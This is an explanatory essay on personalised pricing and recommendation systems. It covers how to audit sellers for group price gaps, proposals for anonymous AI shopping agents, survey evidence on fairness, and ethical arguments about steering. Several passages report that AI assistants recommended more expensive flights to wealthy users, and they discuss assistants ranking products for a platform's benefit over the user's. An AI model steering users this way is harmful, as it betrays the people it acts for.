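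The remaining possible explanation was error in predicting risk. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The actual loans showed a consistent pattern. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

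Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but it would also be disparate treatment. It would cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise approvals of women by 1.5 points. Nobody outside the company could have seen this trade-off.

The profit test covers only people who got a loan. A lender that turned away creditworthy applicants from one group but charged the borrowers it accepted fairly would pass. Estimating people's race can also hide part of a gap between groups, because some people are put in the wrong group.

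A shop could run a simpler version by comparing its average margin on the same product between groups, because it knows what each product cost and doesn't have to wait for repayments. Coots and colleagues point out that higher profits from a group can come from charging people more because they will pay more, and that the test should catch this. The margin is less useful for Birch's recommendations, because a high margin from Daniel's group could mean that Birch pushed expensive kettles at them or that they like expensive kettles.

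### How many shoppers a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one group faces prices 2 percent higher than another. The number of shoppers needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of prices within a group and d is the gap to detect. The 15.7 reflects two common choices: a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. The formula also assumes that the groups are the same size, that prices vary equally within each, and that one shopper's price doesn't affect another's.

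The Instacart study gives a realistic value for s. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8 percent of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8 percent, $4.69 for 22 percent and $4.89 for 62 percent. The average was $4.73 and the standard deviation was $0.27, or 5.8 percent of the average. The auditor therefore needs 15.7 × (5.8 / 2)², or about 130, shoppers in each group.

| Test | Shoppers needed in total |
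| --- | --- |
| 2% gap in the price of the crackers, equal groups | 260 |
| The same, but one group is a tenth of the shoppers | 730 |
| 1% gap in the price of the crackers, equal groups | 1,060 |
| 2% gap in a whole basket, equal groups | 50 |

The last row uses the basket totals from the Target in North Canton, Ohio. Their standard deviation was only about 2.5 percent because high and low prices partly cancelled out. If the other stores were similar, Groundwork Collaborative and its partners had a good chance, with 193 shoppers, of finding a 2 percent gap in basket totals between groups of similar size. If one group made up only a twentieth of the shoppers, the chance would still have been about two in three.

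Much smaller tests can't clear a seller of price discrimination. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the price of the crackers is about 3.6 percentage points, so an auditor who finds no difference can't rule out a gap of 3 percent.

Testing many traits increases the risk of a false positive. If an auditor checks 20 unrelated traits and none of them matters, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 percent level. The auditor should name the important comparisons in advance or apply a stricter significance threshold to each.

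Recommendations vary much more than grocery prices. If the standard deviation of recommended fares is half the average fare, detecting a 2 percent gap takes about 9,800 answers for each group. Collecting that many is easy with invented users and nearly impossible with volunteers. But 9,800 answers to the same 16 invented people mostly show how an assistant treats those 16, so an auditor who wants to generalise also needs more people.

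### When an agent hides the buyer

All these designs assume that the seller can tell customers apart. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that AI agents may prevent this. An agent could shop through its own account, pay with a single-use card and send the goods to a parcel locker. The seller wouldn't know the buyer's name, address or purchase history, so it couldn't set a price by postcode or guess the buyer's race.

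Mukherjee and Chang add that the same anonymity would destroy the evidence of discrimination. To prove disparate treatment, a customer usually points to someone similar from another group who got a better deal, but one anonymous agent looks like any other. To prove disparate impact, she needs results for each group, and the shop's records don't show which group each customer belongs to. She might not even get to request those records, because American courts dismiss complaints that lack specific facts making discrimination plausible, and she can't know those facts without the records.

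If the disguise is perfect, much of that evidence is unnecessary, because a shop that can't distinguish Ruth's agent from Daniel's can't deliberately charge him more. But Mukherjee and Chang accept that the disguise can be imperfect, and that a delivery address, payment details or the technical fingerprint of a device could identify the buyer. A shop needs the address to deliver groceries. The order can also reveal something about the buyer, since a person who buys a blood glucose meter probably has diabetes or lives with someone who does.

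Retailers may refuse to serve anonymous agents because they want the data. Good agents may also cost money, which would leave people who can't afford one visible to sellers. Mukherjee and Chang therefore suggest publicly provided or subsidized agents.

Hiding a buyer's identity from a shop does not prevent the buyer's own AI agent from treating them differently. The shop may not know that the buyer is rich, but an agent that has read the buyer's email can. When assistants steered wealthy users towards expensive flights, every seller's price was fixed and no seller knew who was asking, so the unequal treatment came from the assistants' recommendations.

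Anonymous shopping would make sellers harder to audit, but unequal treatment could still be proved. Priyanshu and colleagues used only invented users and access to the models, without any seller's records. Customers can also supply evidence, as the Instacart volunteers did when they sent in their own traits along with the screenshots. To learn how agents treat real customers, though, an auditor would need logs from the company that runs the agents. Mukherjee and Chang propose that agent providers keep such logs and release them only on a judge's order. Their proposal is aimed at fraud and other abuse, but the same logs could show steering.

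### Who should test, and when a gap matters

In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Walmart and Delta Air Lines, to explain within 45 days what data, tools and procedures they use to set prices (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The orders are part of a market study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Delta, JetBlue, Instacart and Walmart have all denied using personal data to set individual prices (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*). Company documents could confirm or refute those denials far better than more screenshots could. But a list of inputs won't show whether protected groups pay different prices. To find that out, the FTC would need the prices themselves and some way of telling the groups apart.

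On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gave it stricter duties in the EU that an ordinary shop does not have. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that ChatGPT must now undergo independent audits, address risks to consumers who buy online, and give researchers access to data.

The company that chooses what a system optimizes for is best placed to test it, before launch and after each major change, because it has the logs. For small shops, that company is the software vendor. A lamp shop with ten customers could never detect a 2 percent gap, but a vendor with a thousand such shops could pool their records to look for one. Outside auditors would still have to repeat some of the tests, because a company that finds a gap has reasons not to disclose it.

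Testing whether a seller treats groups differently requires sensitive data that sellers mostly lack and perhaps shouldn't have. One solution is for an independent auditor to hold that data. The shop sends the auditor each customer's code and the offers they saw, volunteers tell the auditor their ethnicity or sex, and the auditor returns only group averages to the shop. This keeps the traits away from the system that sets prices, which is particularly important for Maryland food shops because of the state's clause on protected class data.

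No law sets a size at which a retail price gap becomes suspicious. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a hiring process may have a problem if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most-selected group. A similar tolerance would be far too loose for groceries. A 20 percent price gap would cost a family of four almost $3,500 a year, based on Instacart's estimate of what such a family spends, and even a 2 percent gap would cost about $350.

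Statistical significance alone is no better as a trigger. With ten million customers in each group and prices as variable as those of the crackers, a shop would very probably detect a gap of 0.01 percent, which would cost the same family less than $2 a year. An auditor should decide before seeing the results how large a gap matters, perhaps 2 percent for groceries and less for something as expensive as health insurance. If the whole margin of error lies above that threshold, the shop should have to explain the gap. If all of it lies below, the auditor can move on. If the margin includes the threshold, as a range from zero to 4 percent would for groceries, the test was too small and somebody should run a larger one.

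## Whether retail pricing is a sound precedent for recommendation systems

People who call retail pricing a precedent for recommendation systems may mean that shops have treated groups unequally without intending to, so recommendation systems could do the same. Or they may mean that society accepts unequal prices, so it should accept unequal recommendations. People can cite the same history of student discounts and postcode prices to warn of unequal recommendations or to excuse them, and someone can accept either argument while rejecting the other.

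### The argument from possibility

The warning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Sellers who pursue profit treat buyers differently according to what they predict each buyer would pay.
2. Those predictions are related to group membership.
3. A recommendation system trained on revenue does the same thing through its choice of products.
4. Recommendation systems can therefore create gaps between groups that nobody intended.

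The conclusion is only about what can happen, so premise 1 doesn't have to be true of every seller. Most large American chains charge nearly the same price in all their stores, but two examples are enough for the argument. ZipRecruiter tested personalised prices, and a home-decor retailer adopted personalised coupons.

The evidence for premise 2 is also good. It gives reason to expect gaps between groups, but it doesn't show which groups will do worse. Staples' higher prices fell mostly on poorer areas, while The Princeton Review's fell more often on richer areas and on Asian residents.

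Premise 3 is true of Birch, which showed Ruth the $20 kettle and Daniel the $50 one when it ranked products by revenue. The premise depends on the products having different prices. If all of Birch's kettles cost about $20, ranking them by revenue would give almost the same order as ranking them by chance of purchase.

### Systems trained on satisfaction

Suppose Birch instead asks buyers to rate their kettles after a month, and trains its system to recommend the kettle each person would rate highest. That target doesn't reward high prices, so premise 3 no longer applies. Gaps between groups could still arise in other ways.

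Ratings may measure how much people like a product without accounting for its price. Daniel would pay up to $55 for the temperature-controlled kettle and up to $32 for the plain one, but the plain one costs $30 less, so buying it would leave him $7 better off. If his ratings follow what he would pay, the system will still recommend the expensive kettle. If people like Daniel are more common in one group, that group will lose more. Birch could ask whether the kettle was worth the money, but Daniel may honestly say yes without knowing that the plain one would have been a better deal.

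A system can also satisfy most people by giving a few a worse recommendation. Suppose 90 customers would rate a heavy kettle 9 out of 10, and ten customers with weak wrists would rate it 4. All 100 would rate a lighter kettle 7. If the system can't tell the customers apart, it will show everyone the heavy kettle, because its average rating is 8.5 and the lighter kettle's is 7. Better personalisation would fix this by letting the system show the lighter kettle to the ten customers who prefer it.

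A recommendation system that knows exactly what people want may still leave some of them worse off if they make the final choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* models an assistant that knows what each product is worth to each shopper and shortlists the best two. Suppose a shopper used to compare an excellent kettle with a basic one and buy the excellent one. The assistant now shows the excellent kettle beside a good one. Because the two are closer in quality, the difference in price stands out more, and the shopper buys the good one instead. In the model, shoppers as a whole can gain, but some lose more in quality than they save by switching, even though the excellent product has become cheaper.

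Premise 3 is therefore sound for systems trained on revenue, but the conclusion can also be true without such training. The AI assistants that recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users were not instructed to maximise revenue.

### The argument from permission

The excuse has two premises.

1. Society tolerates price differences that follow willingness to pay, and is right to.
2. Recommendations that follow willingness to pay differ from such prices only in form.
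3. Society should therefore tolerate those recommendations too.

CCIA's *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* (2025) defends something close to premise 1. It gives the hypothetical example of a single mother whose grocery app has data showing that she lives in a poorer area, hasn't bought protein for two weeks, and responds to discounts of 25 percent but not 10 percent. The app offers her a discount just large enough to make chicken affordable, and a high-earning professional pays a premium that helps fund her discount.

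The article's evidence applies less directly to this example than it seems to. Its findings on airlines, ride-hailing and electricity concern dynamic pricing, which doesn't require a seller to know anything about an individual buyer. For personalised pricing, it cites a trial in which more than 60 percent of "individual consumers" paid less. The trial appears to be the ZipRecruiter study, in which the customers were businesses buying job adverts.

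### What shoppers say they accept

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed representative samples of Dutch adults about unequal prices twice in 2016. In the April survey, 1,233 people read that a web shop could show two visitors different prices for the same product at the same time. More than 80 percent found this unfair and unacceptable, and over 72 percent favoured a ban. Calling the difference a discount based on online behaviour made it only slightly more popular. About 65 percent still found it unacceptable, and it hardly mattered whether they or other people got the discount.

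In November, 1,202 people rated 15 specific practices on a seven-point scale. The table gives the percentage who chose one of the two most favourable answers minus the percentage who chose one of the two least favourable.

| Practice | Net acceptability |
| --- | --- |
| Supermarket discount for loyalty-card holders | +32 |
| Student discount | +27 |
| Discount for buying five bottles of soda | +17 |
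| Market vendor charges less to people who look poor | −22 |
| Supermarket charges more in a street with high rents | −48 |
| Airline raises the fare when a flight is almost full | −56 |
| Hotel site charges Apple users more | −75 |

These answers don't follow the economist's distinctions. People disliked the supermarket charging more in an expensive street, even though higher costs explain the difference. They also disliked the market vendor charging poor people less, which resembles CCIA's discount on chicken. Yet they liked loyalty cards, which can involve a lot of personal data and discounts that other customers never see. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that people care about whether a practice is open and whether they have a real choice, but find exceptions to both explanations.

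American attitudes look similar. In a nationally representative survey of 1,500 adults in 2005, 76 percent said it would bother them to learn that others paid less for the same products. This dislike also affects what people buy. In a field experiment on more than 50,000 customers, people bought less from a retailer after discovering that it had sold the same product to others for a lower price. *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* (Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies.

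Premise 1 accurately describes public opinion of student discounts and loyalty cards, but not of personalised prices online. The surveys are old, and more than half of the Dutch respondents said they had never experienced such prices, so opinions may have changed.

None of these questions was about recommendations. The most unpopular practice in the Dutch survey resembles the Orbitz case, except that Orbitz didn't charge Apple users more for the same room, so people might object less to what Orbitz did.

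### Whether unequal prices are fair

Elegido (2011), in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination*, argues that a buyer who pays a fair price isn't wronged just because someone else gets a better deal. He imagines a traveller who arrives at a hotel late on a rainy night, pays $300, and learns at breakfast that another guest booked online for $80. He considers $300 a fair price if a substantial portion of guests pay it. Charging one desperate guest $500 would be suspect. In an adaptation for the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, Elegido adds that it is wrong to target people because of their race or gender, but that the wrong lies in the targeting and not in price discrimination itself.

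He also points out that some products would not exist without unequal prices. Coker and Izaret (2020), in *Progressive Pricing*, give the example of a software company that spends $100,000 on development and $1 on each copy. Of its potential customers, 2,500 would pay at most $30, 2,500 at most $10, 5,000 at most $5, and 10,000 at most $1. The best single price is $30, which brings in $72,500 after the cost of the copies and leaves the company with a loss of $27,500. If the company charges each group the most it would pay, it brings in $115,000 after the cost of the copies and makes a profit of $15,000.

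This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks all price discrimination is wrong. It doesn't justify price discrimination by a shop that would be profitable without it, though Elegido thinks that is also permissible.

Marcoux (2006), in *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, disputes that treating buyers equally means charging them the same price. The same price benefits buyers unequally, because those who value the product more keep more surplus. At the lamp shop's single price of $40, for example, the average surplus was $28 in group A and $2 in group B.

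Coker and Izaret, two consultants at Boston Consulting Group, go further and argue that prices that rise with willingness to pay are better than equal prices. They imagine a business journal with two subscribers. Alice earns $25,000 a month and needs the journal for her job. Bob is a student with $2,500 a month who reads it casually. They measure well-being from income as the natural logarithm of income, so an extra dollar adds about ten times as much to Bob's well-being as to Alice's. They assume the journal adds 0.10 to Alice's well-being and 0.05 to Bob's, before subtracting what each loses by paying for it. The first two rows of the table are theirs, and the last applies a pricing rule they suggest.

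| Price for Alice and for Bob | Alice's net gain | Bob's net gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 and $20 | 0.0992 | 0.0420 | 0.1412 |
| $35 and $5 | 0.0986 | 0.0480 | 0.1466 |
| Half of what each would pay ($1,190 and $61) | 0.0512 | 0.0253 | 0.0766 |

The journal earns $40 in both of the first two rows. Charging Alice more and Bob less raises total well-being, narrows the gap and helps the worse-off subscriber. It also does better if gains to people with lower well-being count for more. Coker and Izaret conclude that this kind of pricing is better by all four standards.

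The result depends on keeping the journal's revenue at $40, which a profit-seeking seller has no reason to do. Coker and Izaret suggest charging a share of willingness to pay, such as 50 percent. By their figures, Alice is willing to pay up to about $2,380 and Bob up to about $122, so that rule would narrow the gap between them only by leaving both far worse off than a price of $20 would.

Mazrekaj and colleagues simulated many combinations of incomes and benefits and found that Coker and Izaret's result doesn't always hold. When they included the displeasure people feel at unfair prices or at being watched, fairly small amounts of this displeasure made a single price better by the standards that emphasise total well-being. Personalised prices could still do better by the standards that emphasise equality or the worst-off person.

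Coker and Izaret accept that sellers must not exploit people in need or invade privacy. They don't object to charging buyers more when a high income makes them willing to pay more, but want more scrutiny when the reason is greater need for the product. A pricing system may not be able to tell these cases apart, just as the lamp shop's figures were the same whether group A was rich or had nowhere else to shop.

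In *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, Steinberg (2019) grants that personalised prices could serve more people and reduce some inequalities, but he objects to a future in which companies know the most each person would pay and charge exactly that. If every seller did so, shopping around would be pointless and consumers would gain nothing from having a market. He also thinks such prices deny people equal standing. He imagines a shop telling Bill that he must pay $40 for some DVDs because that is the most he would pay, while Alex pays only $16.

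Steinberg expects competition to be too weak to prevent this, because sellers need market power to charge different prices at all. But the two lamp shops at opposite ends of a street had market power and still undercut each other, and Rhodes and Zhou point out that every consumer pays less in that classic model. Steinberg's objection is therefore strongest where one seller dominates. His point about equal standing doesn't depend on how high prices are, so it still applies when competition lowers them.

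Mazrekaj and colleagues note that software agents could also address the worry about shopping around by comparing options for people. This helps only if the agent gives good advice.

Another objection is that a retailer that personalises prices competes unfairly with the customer for the gains from their trade. On this view, retailers should disclose the practice or stop it. If Alder disclosed it, Daniel would at least know to compare its price with other shops' prices. Disclosure may do less for recommendations, since warnings and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on people choosing e-books.

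Premise 1 is well supported where different prices keep a product available or let people buy who would otherwise go without, but much less so where a seller uses private data to charge more to people who were already buying.

### When sellers profit from mistakes

People sometimes pay more because they are wrong about what they are buying. In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, Bar-Gill (2019) distinguishes prices that target people's preferences from prices that target their misperceptions. He argues that targeting preferences harms consumers but raises efficiency, while targeting misperceptions that inflate demand harms consumers more and may also lower efficiency.

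Mazrekaj and colleagues illustrate this with gym members, who tend to overestimate how often they will go. Suppose a woman expects to visit a gym eight times a month and values each visit at $10, so she would pay up to $80. She actually goes four times, so the membership is worth only $40 to her. If it costs the gym $50 a month to serve her and the gym charges $75, the gym gains $25 and she loses $35, a combined loss of $10.

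The usual defence of price discrimination, that it lets more people buy, fails when some of those people would be better off not buying. Bar-Gill thinks such cases may need legal intervention and suggests that regulators consider personalised rules to match personalised prices.

A recommendation system can profit from the same mistakes without changing any price. Suppose Daniel thinks he will make green tea every day, buys the $50 kettle, and then uses it only for boiling water. It is worth only $32 to him, as the plain kettle would have been, so he has lost $18 when buying the plain one would have gained him $12. A system trained on sales will count this as a success and show the expensive kettle to similar people. A system trained on ratings collected a month later could learn not to, which is an advantage of measuring satisfaction.

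### What a fixed price can't do

The best defence of group pricing, that it lowers the price for some buyers, doesn't apply to steering. This is a reason to doubt premise 2 of the argument from permission, that steering and unequal pricing differ only in form. The lamp shop's group prices saved two people in group B $10 each and brought in two more. Birch can't lower a price by rearranging its page. Somebody who would pay only $16 for a kettle will go without one whatever Birch shows, because its cheapest costs $20.

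Steering can still help people find things. If a traveller would pay $25 for a small kettle that costs $22 but is listed on the tenth page, moving it to the top brings Birch a sale and gives the traveller $3 of surplus. In CCIA's example, an app that couldn't offer the single mother a discount on chicken breast could show her a cheaper cut first.

Helpful recommendations are easier to defend than unequal prices because helping one customer doesn't have to make anyone else worse off. A seller may fund Ruth's discount by charging Daniel more, but showing Ruth the kettle that suits her best takes nothing from him. However, a shop that steers Daniel to a worse product to raise its margin can't defend this by saying that someone else got a lower price in return.

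### What the shopper can't see

Ruth and Daniel can discover Alder's price difference by comparing their prices for the same kettle. If they compare their pages at Birch, they will find different kettles, but they won't learn whether either page was bad. To judge that, Daniel would have to know what else Birch sells and how well it would suit him.

Sugden (2025), in *The market as a public space*, explains why it matters that customers can compare offers. Department stores in Paris, New York and Philadelphia introduced price tags in the 1850s and 1860s. Customers could then browse and compare without haggling or worrying that showing interest in an item would raise its price. Sugden argues for a presumption in favour of public offers, which are made to all potential customers and can be accepted by any of them, though the presumption can be overridden.

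By this definition, Birch's kettles seem to be public offers, since anyone may buy the plain one for $20. But that offer is little use to a customer who never finds it. Sugden also notes that people often work out what they want while browsing, so a page that shows Daniel only expensive kettles may change what he looks for as well as what he buys.

This difference is one of degree. Personalised prices can be hidden too, and the Dutch respondents worried somewhat more about not noticing price changes than about paying more than others. A shop can let customers sort its products by price, which makes them easier to compare. An AI assistant that gives a single recommendation offers no list to sort, so its user depends more heavily on its judgement.

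### Whom the assistant works for

When Alder quotes Daniel $36, it is bargaining for itself, and he knows that. Elegido's argument about fair prices applies to this relationship, but not to one in which Daniel has asked someone for advice. If he paid someone to find him a flight, and that person looked at his bank statement and picked a more expensive flight than he needed, the fact that every passenger on it had paid the same fare would not justify the choice.

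This is the strongest reason to reject premise 2 for AI assistants that act for their users. It is weaker for a shop's own rankings, because customers have long known that shops put profitable products where people will see them. A shop that calls its suggestions "best for you" invites more trust than one that only arranges its shelves, and should be held to a higher standard.

An assistant can rank products honestly within a system designed to serve someone other than the user. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* models a platform that earns commission on the products it hosts but not on those of an outside seller. The platform chooses which products to host and whether the AI makes a shortlist or picks a product. It does at least as well with an AI that picks, and that AI always chooses the best product for the user at current prices. But sellers adjust their prices in response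 to the system, and consumers as a whole can end up with less surplus than under the arrangement the platform would have chosen without AI.

Real services also combine the roles of seller and shopping agent. Amazon's Buy for Me feature finds products from outside merchants and buys them when a customer asks. Amazon also sells to these customers itself, so they may find it hard to tell which role a recommendation came from.
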